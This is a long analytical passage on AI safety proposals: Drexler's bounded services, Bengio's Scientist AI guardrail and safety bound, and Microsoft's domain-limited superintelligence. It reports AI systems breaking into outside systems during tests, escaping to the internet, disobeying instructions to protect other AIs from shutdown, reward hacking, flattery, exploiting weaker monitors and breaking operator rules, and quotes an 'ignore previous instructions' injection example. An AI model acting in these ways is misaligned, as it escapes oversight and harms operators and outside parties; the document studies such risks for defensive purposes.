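Drexler treats broader goals in the same way. An early draft of a paper by Nate Soares imagined a superintelligent system that is told to cure cancer and might then steal resources or kidnap people for experiments. Drexler replies that cancer research consists of many jobs, such as developing techniques, running experiments and allocating money, and nobody has to give them all to one system. Law and regulation already require human oversight of the most sensitive jobs, including treatment of patients.

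A design service might still learn to write descriptions that sway the council. To prevent this, Drexler proposes scoring advice by what would happen if the client followed it, regardless of how likely the client is to do so. Suppose design A would be worth 100 points to the city but has only a 40% chance of being accepted, while design B would be worth 70 and has a 90% chance. If the service is scored on actual results, its expected score is 40 for A and 63 for B, so it proposes B. It could score even higher by describing A misleadingly enough to get it accepted. If the service is instead scored on what would happen if the council accepted its proposal, it proposes A and has nothing to gain from misleading the council. This is a more precise version of Karnofsky's answer to Yudkowsky, that a tool's search should leave out people's reactions. This scoring method does not correct a bad forecast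 of what A is worth.

### Bounded tasks and instrumental goals

Drexler's case for safety depends on the claim that a bounded task gives a system no reason to seek power, because the system gains nothing from resources it could use only after its deadline. He adds that harder optimisation can make a service safer if its score penalises resource use and side effects. Planning beyond the task would then be wasteful, and well-optimised components would have no spare time for it.

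The enchanted broomstick keeps pouring because another bucket still adds 0.0009 to its expected score. If each bucket also subtracted 0.001 points, pouring would lower the expected score, so the broomstick would stop. Designers therefore need to set the penalties correctly as well as the deadline. Drexler suggests using models that predict human approval to identify the side effects people would mind, but these predictions are proxies too.

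*Framework for a Hypercapable World* makes the stronger claim that optimisation means minimising resource use. This is not always true. If extra computing power adds more to a service's score than it costs, optimising harder means using more of it.

In July 2026, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face and broke into outside systems during a test, which is about as bounded as a task can be. This is evidence against relying on bounded tasks alone. In a later essay, Drexler accepts that reward hacking is a real risk, but treats it as a problem for engineering and governance rather than an inevitable result of high ability. Even if he is right, a budget and a deadline do not confine a service unless someone also controls what it can access.

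In *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, an essay from November 2025, Drexler also argues that evolution selected animals for survival, whereas developers select models for how well they perform tasks, not for persistence. This is a good reason not to expect AI systems to have an animal's drive to survive. But the argument about instrumental goals does not depend on such a drive. It assumes only that continued operation helps with whatever developers reward. Drexler accepts that argument for systems that persistently pursue unbounded goals, but maintains that a system can be highly capable without such goals.

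### AI that improves AI

Drexler thinks AI could improve AI just as quickly without the kind of agent that many accounts of superintelligence begin with, which rewrites its own software, gets better at rewriting it, and soon leaves people far behind. If AI can eventually automate every human task, it can automate every task in AI research, because people do those tasks now. The tasks include devising training methods, searching for better network designs, writing benchmarks and designing chips, and none of them requires a system that can do everything.

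One service might propose a network design, another might train the network, and a third might test it. If the result is better than the existing tools, developers use it in the next round. The process can keep accelerating even though none of the systems ever modifies itself.

Drexler also argues that learning inside each separate agent would be uncompetitive. In a day, 1,000 self-driving cars together gather as much experience as a single car would in almost three years. The manufacturer can train a new version on all of this experience, test it, and send it to every car.

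Drexler argues that human oversight need not slow this process down. People can cause delays by taking part in the research, but they can set its objectives and watch for danger from outside. He thinks basic research needs little human involvement because a new algorithm does not act on the world by itself. Applications do act on the world, and he expects people to guide work on them closely, since that work includes finding out what clients want.

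This division works only if research systems stay in the laboratory, and the OpenAI research model that gained internet access in 2026 did not. Drexler also does not say what the people watching should look for or when they should intervene, which is hard to decide if the research produces results faster than anyone can read them.

### Why Drexler expects markets to favour services

A company that uses a quantilizer or MONA gives up some performance. Drexler claims that bounded services give up little or no performance, because ordinary engineering already favours them. Engineers can test a component by itself, reuse it in other products and compare it with a competitor's. An agent that did everything would need the same functions, but they would be harder to inspect inside it.

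Drexler also expects cost to keep services narrow. One vehicle can't both set speed records and carry a busload of passengers, and by the same reasoning, a company would not pay for abilities that a service doesn't use. Customers want specific tasks done, such as driving cars or designing spacecraft, so Drexler concludes that general agents offer "no compelling value". Safety guidelines that ask companies to continue as they are would be easier to adopt than ones that hold them back. Gwern Branwen instead forecasts that economic pressure will turn tools into agents.

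Drexler accepts that competition will lead people to hand some decisions to machines, as in missile defence and high-frequency trading, which are too fast for humans. But he argues that the quality of a strategic decision matters more than its speed, and that a system able to make excellent decisions could also suggest excellent options. Leaders could approve a strategy that allows for quick responses, or choose quickly from a list if they had to.

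This argument is convincing for a council choosing a bridge, but less so for the many decisions that fall between strategy and split-second control. A parcel company's manager can set the year's strategy and let the vans brake automatically, but someone also has to decide every night which depot gets extra drivers and which customers wait. Each of these decisions may be too small to justify waking a manager, but together they determine how the company runs.

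Drexler names some ways markets could favour harmful systems. If developers compete on popularity, advice that pleases people may drive out advice that helps them, much as sensational news does. He also says that agents with open-ended goals, such as making money, present "particularly difficult problems". Someone who wants to make as much money as possible, with no further supervision, has a reason to use such an agent, because no single bounded service would do this.

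Drexler does not think that weak incentives to build general agents will be enough to prevent them. So many people want to build AGI that he expects it to "be realized unless actively prevented". Markets would largely keep ordinary companies to bounded services, but somebody would still have to stop or contain the exceptions.

### Whether one agent would do the work better

Shah and Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, took the services model seriously but doubted it would remain competitive with integrated agents. An agent that has learned many subjects together can use what it knows about river currents when it schedules the cranes. Separate services have to pass that knowledge through whatever connections their engineers built, and some of it may get lost.

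Drexler had already argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* that a complex job has distinct parts whether or not one system does them all. Human organisations divide such work among specialists for this reason. He also doubted that training a single system on everything would be efficient. In 2019, researchers struggled to get a system to transfer what it had learned even between similar games, so he saw no reason to expect a large advantage from learning conversation, driving and AI research together.

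That view was reasonable given the evidence at the time, but language models have since proved it wrong. Training on a huge range of text gave one model useful abilities in many subjects. By 2023, Drexler had conceded that this significantly weakened his argument about the complexity of general agents, though he did not think it decisive. He also accepted that such agents might be easier to build than he had thought.

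### Whether the services add up to an agent

Even if every service is bounded, the whole collection might pursue a goal of its own. Drexler answers that a group of rational agents need not behave like one rational agent. For example, suppose three services review bridge designs A, B and C. The safety service ranks them A, B, C, the cost service B, C, A, and the traffic service C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No ranking of the designs fits all three majority preferences, so the group is not maximising any single score.

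Drexler also thinks that designers can prevent services from conspiring. They can have some services propose plans and score others on finding faults in those plans, and they can restrict what the services remember and how they communicate. A fixed program that only maps an input to an output cannot negotiate with another program.

These arguments show that a set of services need not be an agent, but a particular set could still be one. Companies, for example, seek money and resist closure even though the people in them have conflicting aims. Drexler accepts that organisations pursue instrumental goals, that there is "no bright line" between agents and other systems, and that researchers need to study how agent-like behaviour could emerge from services.

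Suppose the city building the bridge replaces its council and engineers with a service that chooses the design, releases the budgets and revises the plan to maximise toll income. The other services keep the same tasks, budgets and deadlines, but the whole system now pursues a goal with little human involvement, so it is an agent. This suggests that human decisions kept the original system from being an agent, although dividing it into services did make it easier to inspect and interrupt.

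The remaining objection to Drexler's proposal is that the city could make this change quickly once it had the other services. He agrees that advanced services would make dangerous agents easier to build, but replies that they would also give people superhuman advice and security before such agents arrived. This helps only if the services come first and their owners spend enough of the intervening time preparing defences.

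### The 2019 picture in 2026

A company can now use the same general model to translate a contract, plan a route and write software, although Drexler predicted that an efficient translation system would never plan a vehicle's path. His comparison with race cars and buses overlooked that a broad model is expensive to train but cheap to copy, so a developer can spread the training cost over thousands of uses.

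This matters for safety as well as for forecasting, because Drexler counted on components lacking abilities their tasks did not require. A general model that designs the bridge's foundations may also be capable of breaking into the city's computers. Its limits then come mostly from its instructions, permissions and budget. These are part of the scaffold, and the city can change them without building a new model.

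Drexler's account of how large jobs get done has proved more accurate. Developers now often split such jobs among teams of agents, each with a bounded subtask. The writer Tomas Pueyo describes an extreme example in which researchers used an older, cheaper version of ChatGPT to complete a million-step task without an error. They divided the task into tiny subtasks and had several agents vote on each one.

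Suppose a model gets one step in a hundred wrong. Alone, it would make about 10,000 mistakes in a million steps. If nine copies vote on every step and their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong only about once in 80 million steps, so a million-step task has about a 99% chance of finishing without an error.

However, copies of one model may share blind spots, and voting cannot correct a mistake that they all make. The critics of the bridge designs may also miss the designers' mistakes if both run on the same model. *Framework for a Hypercapable World* relies on varied training, opposing roles and restricted communication to make components check one another. Varied training is harder to arrange when a few general models perform most of the tasks.

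Drexler also writes in that essay that systems with many components "have become dominant", that coordinating them has become central, and that so-called agentic workflows organise work on particular tasks without pursuing goals of their own. He concludes that AI has continued to develop in the direction he described. His evidence for the dominance of multi-component systems is a February 2024 statement from Berkeley AI Research that they were increasingly producing the best results, which is a weaker claim than his and old by the standards of this field.

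Ngo and Shah's doubts about narrow components look justified, while Drexler can claim to have anticipated that large jobs would be divided and that AI would be improved through separate, fixed models. It is still unclear from the teams of 2026 whether bounded subtasks keep the whole system bounded. A team resembles Drexler's bridge project if a person chooses the plan and approves each stage, but it resembles the version without a council if another model divides the job, assigns the parts and accepts the results.

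## Scientist AI, a predictor without goals

Drexler relied on deadlines, budgets and human decisions to keep a collection of services from becoming an agent. Yoshua Bengio instead wants to build a general system that has no goals because it only estimates how likely statements are to be true. Bengio won the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for his work on deep learning. In June 2025 he launched LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, to develop this system, called Scientist AI. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, philanthropists backed it with $40 million.

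An oracle is a system that only answers questions. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes training one in a way that makes it very unlikely to develop aims of its own. Most earlier work tried to contain an oracle that might already have such aims. Michael Cohen, a co-author of the paper, also worked on Boxed Myopic AI.

### Where unwanted goals come from

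Developers train a language model to imitate human text by predicting the next word, then reward it for answers that people approve of. Bengio and colleagues argue that both stages create "implicit agency", goal-directed behaviour that the designers never specified. People protect themselves, bargain and deceive in the text they write, so a model that imitates them may do the same. Rewarding approval trains the model to give answers that people like, which can lead to flattery and perhaps deception.

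In an interview with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Bengio pointed to experiments in which AI models disobeyed instructions to protect other AIs from shutdown. He finds this hard to explain as reward-seeking, but easy to explain as imitation of people, who protect others like themselves. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, thought trouble was more likely to come from the enormous effort companies put into training agents to pursue explicit goals. Bengio said he worried about both imitation and this kind of training.

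Bengio's September 2026 post *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* discusses the attack on Hugging Face and other incidents that year in which agents coordinated towards goals nobody had specified. The incidents fit his diagnosis, but developers had trained the agents both to imitate people and to get results, so the incidents don't show how much each kind of training contributed.

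### From a sentence to a probability

Scientist AI would learn from much the same text as a chatbot, but software would first label every piece of it. The software would label direct measurements, program outputs and proven theorems as facts, in the form "X is true". It would label everything else as a communication act, in the form "someone claimed X", with the source and date. Bengio and colleagues call this step contextualization.

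Their example is the claim in the Flat Earth Society's FAQ that "The Earth is constantly accelerating upward at 9.8 m/s²", which the society uses to explain why things fall. The software records only that the society stated this in 2025, which is true even if the claim is false.

During training, the system has to explain why the society wrote the sentence. A component called the Explainer proposes reasons, each a plain statement that may be true or false. One must be that the claim itself is true. Another might be that the society's members share a false belief. The predictor, a neural network, then gives each statement a probability.

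These probabilities are meant to match the Bayesian posterior, which is what a perfect reasoner would conclude from a starting point, called the prior, and all the data. Suppose the two explanations start with equal odds, and each makes it equally likely that the society would write the sentence. Reading the sentence then does not change the odds, and neither do a thousand repetitions if a shared belief would explain them equally well. But gravity is about half a percent stronger at the poles than at the equator, which does not fit a flat disc pushing everything upward at one rate. If such measurements are a million times more probable on a round Earth, the claim has a probability of about one in a million.

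If a user asks for the probability that the Earth is accelerating upward, the predictor returns a number close to zero, but if the user asks how likely the society is to say so, it returns a number close to one. Bengio argues that an ordinary chatbot can answer only the second kind of question, because it learned what people would write.

A physicist could read the example sentence as true, because in general relativity the ground does accelerate upward at 9.8 m/s² relative to a freely falling object. Bengio and colleagues require the predictor to become less certain when a question has several reasonable meanings, but they assume it will learn to do this. They also specify what contextualization must achieve without providing an algorithm for it.

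### The guardrail

Ordinary software, which Bengio and colleagues call the scaffold, decides whether to release the predictor's number. It asks the predictor how likely some harm H is if the number goes out, and how likely H is if the system gives no answer. It then compares the two on a scale of log-odds:

increase in risk = logit Q(H | release) − logit Q(H | no answer),

where Q is the predictor's estimate and logit(p) = log(p/(1 − p)). If the increase reaches a threshold α, the scaffold withholds the number. An answer about the Flat Earth claim would hardly change the risk of anything, so the scaffold releases it.

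LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives an example in which the scaffold refuses to answer a user and returns "noprediction" instead. The user asks whether certain steps would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor puts the chance at 55%, but estimates a 30% chance that releasing this figure would lead to serious harm. If the chance of harm without an answer were 1%, answering would multiply the odds of harm by about 42, an increase of 3.7 in log-odds.

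Limiting the risk from each answer does not by itself limit the total risk. If each answer is allowed to raise the odds of harm by 1%, and the effects multiply, then 500 answers can raise them about 145-fold. Repeated use of a quantilizer has the same problem. Bengio and colleagues therefore assume separately that the guardrail would keep the total risk acceptable if the predictor's estimates were ideal, and they say designers must check this for each use. The guardrail also treats silence as safe, but it may not be when someone urgently needs a medical answer.

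### Consequence-invariance

A system that gains from accurate forecasts may have a reason to make them come true. LawZero illustrates this with a footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose the World Cup, plays for Brazil, and loses on purpose.

Consequence-invariance is meant to remove that reason. It requires that training must not reward, penalise or select a predictor because of what happens after people use its answers. Developers train the predictor on a fixed dataset and compare its answers with what the data support. They must not choose between two finished versions based on which forecast better in use, since that would favour a version that influenced events. The predictor can still learn to forecast the effects of its own answers, which is necessary for the guardrail to work.

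The formal definition uses symmetry. Training is consequence-invariant if it treats a predictor and its relabelled version alike for every relabelling of future events that leaves the past and the prior unchanged. An example of such a relabelling is swapping heads and tails in a future coin toss.

A simplified version of an example in the paper shows what this rules out. A counter starts at 0 and moves up or down by 1 at each step. The predictor announces a chance between 25% and 75% that it will move up, and that becomes the actual chance. A predictor could announce 75% whenever the counter is below 10 and 25% whenever it is above. These forecasts would all be correct, and they would drive the counter to 10 and hold it there. A predictor that stays the same when up and down are swapped must pull towards −10 as strongly as towards 10, so it cannot hold the counter at 10.

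It could still hold the counter at 0, because the swap does not change 0. Bengio and colleagues point out this gap and add that the strength of the protection depends on how many such symmetries the real world has, which they do not analyse. They apply the definition to training and do not expect every intermediate predictor to satisfy it, since a half-trained network will make lopsided errors.

### The safety bound

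A network may turn out dangerous even if nothing in its training rewards danger. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of a chosen harm by more than a limit set by the designers. They prove that, at every step of training,

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C<sub>bad</sub> × R<sub>shell</sub>.

Both factors refer to the training loss, which measures how far a predictor's answers are from the Bayesian posterior. All the networks that could exist before training can be sorted into narrow bands of nearly equal loss. R<sub>shell</sub> is the largest share of dangerous networks in any band. C<sub>bad</sub> is the largest factor by which training multiplies the dangerous share within any band.

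In each band, the dangerous share after training is at most C<sub>bad</sub> times the share before training, which is itself at most R<sub>shell</sub>. The overall probability is an average over the bands, so it cannot exceed C<sub>bad</sub> × R<sub>shell</sub>, which proves the bound. An example with invented numbers illustrates how much the bound depends on the two factors.

| R<sub>shell</sub> | C<sub>bad</sub> | Upper limit on the probability of a dangerous predictor |
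|---|---|---|
| One in a billion | 10 | One in 100 million |
| One in a billion | 1 million | One in 1,000 |
| One in a billion | 1 billion | 100%, so no guarantee |

The theorem requires only that C<sub>bad</sub> be finite. The case that the product is small rests on less formal arguments about each factor.

For R<sub>shell</sub>, the argument is that serious harm takes many coordinated errors. In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio compares this to winning at Go by luck. If one move in 100 is good enough and a game takes 100 moves, a random player wins with probability 10<sup>−200</sup>. The paper gives a similar example in which Scientist AI checks a mental-health chatbot's replies. To harm 100 healthy users, the predictor might have to approve 100 damaging replies to each. If 1% of the networks in a band make any given error, and the errors are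 independent, the share that makes all 10,000 is 10<sup>−20,000</sup>.

Bengio and colleagues say that the 1% is only illustrative and that the theorem does not assume independence, but independence matters a great deal. If one network in a million has a single flaw, such as rating flattery as harmless, that produces all 10,000 errors, then R<sub>shell</sub> is at least one in a million. Errors that follow from one mistaken idea need no further coordination, and neural networks learn general ideas more readily than thousands of separate answers.

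The argument for a small C<sub>bad</sub> is that nothing in training pushes the network towards harm. A Go program finds winning moves because its developers reward winning, whereas Scientist AI gets no reward for influencing the world. Training could therefore make dangerous networks more common only by accident, if they shared some property that it does favour. This is a good reason to expect a lower C<sub>bad</sub> than in a system rewarded for results, but it does not provide a numerical estimate. Bengio and colleagues concede in an appendix that the argument for rarity can fail if the harmful errors barely affect the loss. They therefore require training to include enough questions about harm.

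The paper acknowledges that nobody can directly compute R<sub>shell</sub> or C<sub>bad</sub> in practice. Researchers could refute a claimed value of R<sub>shell</sub> by finding many dangerous predictors within one band, but failing to find them would not confirm it. Untrained networks almost never predict well, so sampling them at random would reveal little about the low-loss bands where a finished predictor should lie. For C<sub>bad</sub>, the paper suggests testing whether anything the training process responds to, such as the size of its corrections to the network, helps identify dangerous networks among those with similar loss.

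A simpler result does not assume that C<sub>bad</sub> is small. With enough computing power, the predictor approaches the Bayesian posterior, and the system becomes safe if the guardrail works well with ideal estimates. But this result applies only in the limit, which no real system reaches.

In April 2026, Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the mathematics made such harm "astronomically unlikely". LawZero's later paper, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), describes the result more cautiously, as a formal case that rests on assumptions and not as an absolute guarantee.

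### Harms outside the bound

The bound covers only harm that arises because the predictor has developed something like a hidden goal, not harm from people misusing an honest predictor. For example, a government could ask which of its opponents are most likely to organise a protest, and a well-calibrated answer would help it. Bengio now thinks people using AI to seize power may be a more likely catastrophe than accidental loss of control, partly because he sees a way to prevent loss of control.

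The bound also does not cover errors caused by limited data. If the data contain little about a new chemical, even a perfect reasoner may underestimate its danger. The theorem measures risk using the Bayesian posterior's predictions, so a hazard that the data do not reveal does not count against the predictor.

The bound also does not apply to agents that use the predictor as a component, or to several predictors that interact. Bengio and colleagues leave attacks by hostile users to later work, though they expect the labels to help. For example, if a web page contains the words "ignore previous instructions", the system records that somebody wrote them and has no reason to follow them.

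### Inner optimisers and hidden knowledge

Training a network for accuracy might produce an inner optimiser, a part of the network that pursues an aim of its own. It might predict well during training and then underestimate the risk of certain actions once people relied on it. Bengio and colleagues reply that the bound does not depend on what causes the errors. An inner optimiser would still need a coordinated pattern of errors, which they argue is rare, and training would not reward it for causing harm. The predictor also keeps no memory between questions, which makes it harder to carry out a long-running plan.

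This reply is convincing for an inner optimiser that sacrifices accuracy during training, because training would tend to remove it. It is less convincing for one that errs only on questions that do not appear in training, because training does not penalise those errors. In that case, the argument again depends on how rare such networks are and how well the training questions cover the situations that matter.

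A network may also represent facts that do not appear in its answers. Alignment researchers call the problem of extracting these facts "eliciting latent knowledge". Scientist AI addresses it by stating its hidden causes in ordinary language, so people can ask about them directly. The Explainer's reasons have to improve the predictions, and training penalises reasons that do not support the conclusion. Bengio and colleagues accept that this solves only part of the problem, since a network may represent things that never appear in its output.

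Bengio argues that a partial solution is enough for safety. He expects that, with enough data and computing power, the predictor's confident answers will be true, even if it sometimes answers "unknown" when it could have given a more informative answer. A guardrail that blocks every action it cannot confidently classify as safe would then be somewhat less useful but still safe.

Bengio said the hardest part of the plan might be preventing the meaning of these hidden statements from drifting. For example, most evidence about harm consists of people's reports of it. A predictor might come to use "this will cause harm" to mean "people will report harm", and the two would agree in nearly all its data. They would differ when an action harmed people without their noticing. Bengio and colleagues answer that a wrong meaning should fit the evidence less well across paraphrases, translations and measurements,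 and that a shift that happened to favour a particular harm should be rare. In this example, however, the wrong meaning would fit most of the evidence, and that single shift would produce all the errors a dangerous plan required.

### Self-fulfilling predictions

A forecast can change the outcome it describes. For example, a depot can fail because a planner predicted that it would. Suppose that if the planner announces a 10% chance of failure, the manager keeps investing and the chance is 10%, but if the planner announces 80%, the manager stops investing and the chance becomes 80%. Both forecasts would be accurate, so requiring accuracy does not determine which one to give.

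Bengio and colleagues treat the announcement as an action whose effects the predictor can forecast. The scaffold looks for a number q that the predictor would still endorse after q had gone out:

q = Q(the depot fails | the system announces q).

If several numbers satisfy this, the scaffold picks one using a written rule that people can inspect, such as taking the number with the least predicted harm. If none does, it picks the one that comes closest. Training never rewards the predictor for the result.

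This is better than ignoring a forecast's effects, which would make many forecasts wrong. But a rule that picks 10% because failure is bad steers the depot's future, as a hidden goal might. Unlike a hidden goal, the rule is something the company can read and change.

### Experiments and money

LawZero has so far published much more theory than evidence. The list of publications in LawZero's *Research* includes one experiment, which used existing language models from the Llama, Olmo and Qwen families, with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers altered the models' internal signals while the models read a passage. The models could easily identify which sentence the researchers had tampered with, often with perfect accuracy. The researchers suggest that models might detect in a similar way that they are in training. This supports the worry that models behave differently under test, but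 the experiment did not test Scientist AI or whether the new training method produces an honest predictor.

*Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence* (2026), a summary of the interview, describes two sets of planned experiments. In one, LawZero would train small models from scratch and compare them with ordinary models of the same size trained on the same data. In the other, it would adapt existing open models, which is quicker but gives up the mathematical guarantees because those models have already learned to imitate people. The first set would be more informative, but even if it succeeded, it would not show whether the method works at the scale of the leading models.

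According to the same summary, LawZero has about $35 million in funds, and a model at that scale would cost billions. Bengio expects the method to add little to the cost of training, since it uses the same kinds of network and much of the same data. But he says LawZero could not train such a model itself and would need companies, governments or philanthropists to pay for it.

### From predictor to agent

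In the abstract of his talk *Avoiding Uncontrolled Agency with the Scientist AI*, Bengio says AI agents' abilities are growing rapidly partly because of the commercial value of automating human tasks. A company that wants its vans rerouted overnight has little use for a system that only reports probabilities. *Some Thoughts on Bengio’s Scientist AI*, a critique of an earlier version of the plan, predicts that LawZero will always be behind laboratories that let their systems explore. The critique argues that science requires action because observations alone often cannot show what causes what.

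Bengio and colleagues reply that people or the scaffold can run the experiments and record the results as new data. The predictor can therefore learn from the results of actions without being rewarded for acting. This answers the objection about causes, though a laboratory that worked this way might still be slower than one where an agent chose each experiment.

LawZero's more immediate answer to competition is to offer the predictor as a guardrail to companies that build agents. An agent would propose each action, and the predictor would estimate the chance of harm before the action went ahead. Bengio had already suggested this in *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution* (2025). A guardrail suits a competitive market better than Karnofsky's tool, because an automatic check takes much less time than a manager's approval.

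When the predictor is used as a guardrail, it still has no goals of its own, but the system as a whole is an agent. Safety then depends on whether the predictor can recognise what the agent is doing. Bengio thinks a guardrail needs less computing power than the agent because it specialises in predicting harm, but he also says an agent may find loopholes in a less capable monitor. Wiblin estimated that the computing cost would roughly double if the guardrail had to match the agent, and Bengio agreed. A company could save that money by using a weaker guardrail, or get more work from its agent by raising α.

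LawZero also plans an agentic Scientist AI. Its software would use the predictor to estimate how likely each possible action is to achieve the user's goal without causing harm, and then carry out a promising one. This wouldn't require retraining the predictor. As Bengio said in his earlier talk, people can turn the predictor into an agent by asking it what an agent would do, which brings back the problem of instrumental goals. The paper also explains how to recover an ordinary chatbot's next-word predictions from the predictor.

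The predictor's errors matter more when an agent uses it to search for good actions than when it answers single questions. The predicted chance of success without harm is a proxy, and the search can select actions that the predictor has misjudged. Suppose the predictor wrongly passes one harmful action in 10,000. It will usually stop an agent that proposes one harmful action at random. But if an agent searches through a million harmful actions, about 100 will pass, and the agent will choose one of them if they also have the highest predicted chance of success.

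Bengio's remedy is to use one network as both agent and guardrail, and to train it so that the agent does not exploit questions on which the guardrail is uncertain. The network would also estimate how reliable each of its answers is, and the system would reject actions for which that estimate was low. This could work if the estimates are low where the network is unreliable, but it does not help with errors made confidently. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the mathematics for the predictor extends to such an agent. The July paper does not include that extension and leaves the safety of agents to future work.

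An agentic Scientist AI would therefore give up the original proposal's defining limit, its lack of agency, and rely instead on a claim that the agent is honest. Bengio expects companies to want such an agent because they would no longer have to choose between safety and staying competitive. That would be true only if the agent were as capable as its rivals, which nobody has tested yet. Bengio also accepts that someone could remove the guardrail or tell the system to preserve itself, so he wants international agreements as well as a better way to train AI.

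## Microsoft's plan for superhuman AI limited to particular fields

LawZero would need outside funding to build a large version of its system, whereas Microsoft has the money and already sells AI to businesses around the world. In November 2025 Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division and co-founded DeepMind, announced a team to build what he calls humanist superintelligence.

### What Suleyman promised

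Superintelligence usually means AI that far exceeds people at every kind of cognitive work. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025) proposes systems that are superhuman but "tend towards the domain specific", with "real restrictions on autonomy". He writes that nobody he has met can say how to contain a system designed to keep getting smarter than people. A series of systems, each superhuman in one field, should be easier to control.

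He names three fields: a personal AI companion for everyone, medicine, and clean energy. Only medicine would narrow the AI much. The companion is supposed to help people learn, get things done and think through personal problems, which takes nearly every ability a general assistant has. The energy work is also broad, covering new materials, batteries, power grids, supply chains and nuclear fusion.

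Suleyman does not specify which decisions a person would have to make or how long a system could run unattended. In December 2025 he also pledged that Microsoft would not continue to develop a system with "the potential to run away from us", according to Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Pledges to Create ‘Human Aligned’ Super Intelligence* (2025). Microsoft would itself decide when a system had that potential.

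Drexler expected markets to favour bounded services, but Suleyman expects competition to work against his plan. He writes that less safe kinds of superintelligence may develop faster and operate more freely, and that overcoming this will take coordination between companies and governments.

Until 2025, Microsoft's contract with OpenAI barred it from pursuing its own artificial general intelligence and set a numerical cap on the computing power it could use to train a model, as Goldman and Kahn (2025) report in *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’*. The purpose was presumably commercial, but OpenAI could enforce these limits. Suleyman called the cap "a big limitation", and he announced the new team once Microsoft had negotiated its release from these limits. He promised other limits in their place, which Microsoft sets and enforces itself.

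### The medical results

Suleyman's main evidence for superhuman AI in a single field is MAI-DxO, a program that diagnoses patients. He reports that it solved 85% of the difficult cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* publishes as challenges, while human doctors "max out at about 20%".

Harsha Nori and colleagues at Microsoft described the test in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025). They turned 304 of the journal's cases into step-by-step exercises. The doctor or program starts with a short description of the patient and must ask for everything else, such as recent travel or the result of a scan. A language model with the full case file answers these requests, and every visit and test adds to the total cost.

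| Who made the diagnosis | Correct | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 20% | $2,963 |
| OpenAI's o3 model alone | 79% | $7,850 |
| o3 with MAI-DxO | 80% | $2,396 |
| o3 with MAI-DxO, set for highest accuracy | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The comparison put the doctors at a disadvantage, because they were generalists and worked without colleagues, textbooks or internet searches. The 20% was their average, though Suleyman presents it as their maximum. Every patient in the test was ill, so the test could not measure how often the program would diagnose a disease in a healthy person.

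MAI-DxO is a scaffold around a general model. It has the model play a panel of five doctors, who propose diagnoses, choose tests, argue against the leading theory, watch the cost and check for mistakes. The same scaffold improved models from Google, Anthropic and other developers. Since o3 scored 79% without it, nearly all the diagnostic skill came from a model that can also write software and draft contracts. MAI-DxO mainly made the diagnoses cheaper. The results are good evidence that AI can solve hard cases, but they provide little evidence about whether a system confined to medicine could.

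### Ways to keep a model to one field

The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors, recommends research on limiting each of autonomy, generality and intelligence. It describes systems with all three as the hardest to control. A robotic lawn mower has only autonomy and AlphaFold has only intelligence, so both are easy to control. The statement also warns that methods for removing dangerous abilities are not always reliable or competitive.

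One method is to filter the training data so that the model never reads about a subject. Kyle O'Brien and colleagues (2025) removed text that could help someone make biological weapons and trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on the rest. The models then resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on the missing material. The Singapore Consensus describes them as more than ten times as resistant as models that developers had made safe only after the main training. O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss of unrelated abilities. But the filtered models could still use the dangerous information if someone gave it to them, so a model with a search engine could look up much of what its developers had left out.

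Unlearning trains a finished model to do badly on a chosen subject. It takes less computing than training a new model on filtered data, but is much easier to reverse. The best methods that the Singapore Consensus cites withstand only several hundred steps of retraining, which suggests that they suppress the knowledge without removing it. This is a serious weakness in a model that anyone can download and retrain. It matters less if the developer keeps the model on its own computers, although the developer could still reverse the unlearning.

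Both methods remove one subject from a general model, whereas Microsoft's plan would require removing nearly everything except one subject. That is much harder because subjects overlap. A medical model has to read doctors' notes, calculate doses, judge statistics and explain bad news to a patient. A model that can do all this has much of what it needs to write advertisements or commit fraud. Removing text about biological weapons does not test whether anyone can separate medicine from other subjects.

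Developers also have less incentive to filter out whole fields than to filter out weapons text. The Singapore Consensus points out that developers can share filters for weapons text because none of them benefits from having it in their data. A developer that filtered out law and programming to build a medical model, however, would give an advantage to rivals whose models knew all three.

Another approach, called sandboxing, leaves the model general but restricts the programs it can reach. A hospital could let a diagnostic model read test results but give it no access to email, payments or the internet. This limits the harm from a mistake regardless of the model's knowledge, as long as the restrictions have no gaps and the hospital does not loosen them to get more work done.

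### Rules that software can enforce

Ordinary software can also check each action before it happens. Hong, She and colleagues (2026) studied such checks in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, using agents with a fixed set of tasks, including an airline's customer-service agent. One of the airline's rules bars the agent from helping a customer who has already flown part of the trip. Developers had written this rule only in the agent's instructions, and the agent sometimes cancelled flights that had already taken place. If the cancellation program itself looks up the flight and blocks any cancellation the rule forbids, the agent cannot break the rule even when it reasons badly.

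A better model makes fewer such mistakes but still makes some. On the test that includes the airline, replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 cut the share of runs that broke a rule from 52% to 20%. Across three sets of tests, Hong and colleagues found that software could enforce 74% of the security and safety requirements, and that 95% of those requirements needed only a simple check. Agents with these checks completed at least as many tasks as agents without them, perhaps because an agent tries something permitted after a check blocks its first attempt.

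That leaves about a quarter of the requirements to the model's judgement. For instance, a parcel company's software can check that a manager has approved any refund above $50, but it cannot easily check whether the agent was right to blame the customer for a broken vase. The checks also cover only the requirements that somebody wrote down. Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 sets of safety tests for agents and found that 85% stated no requirements that anyone could verify. The rest were all for agents with a limited job.

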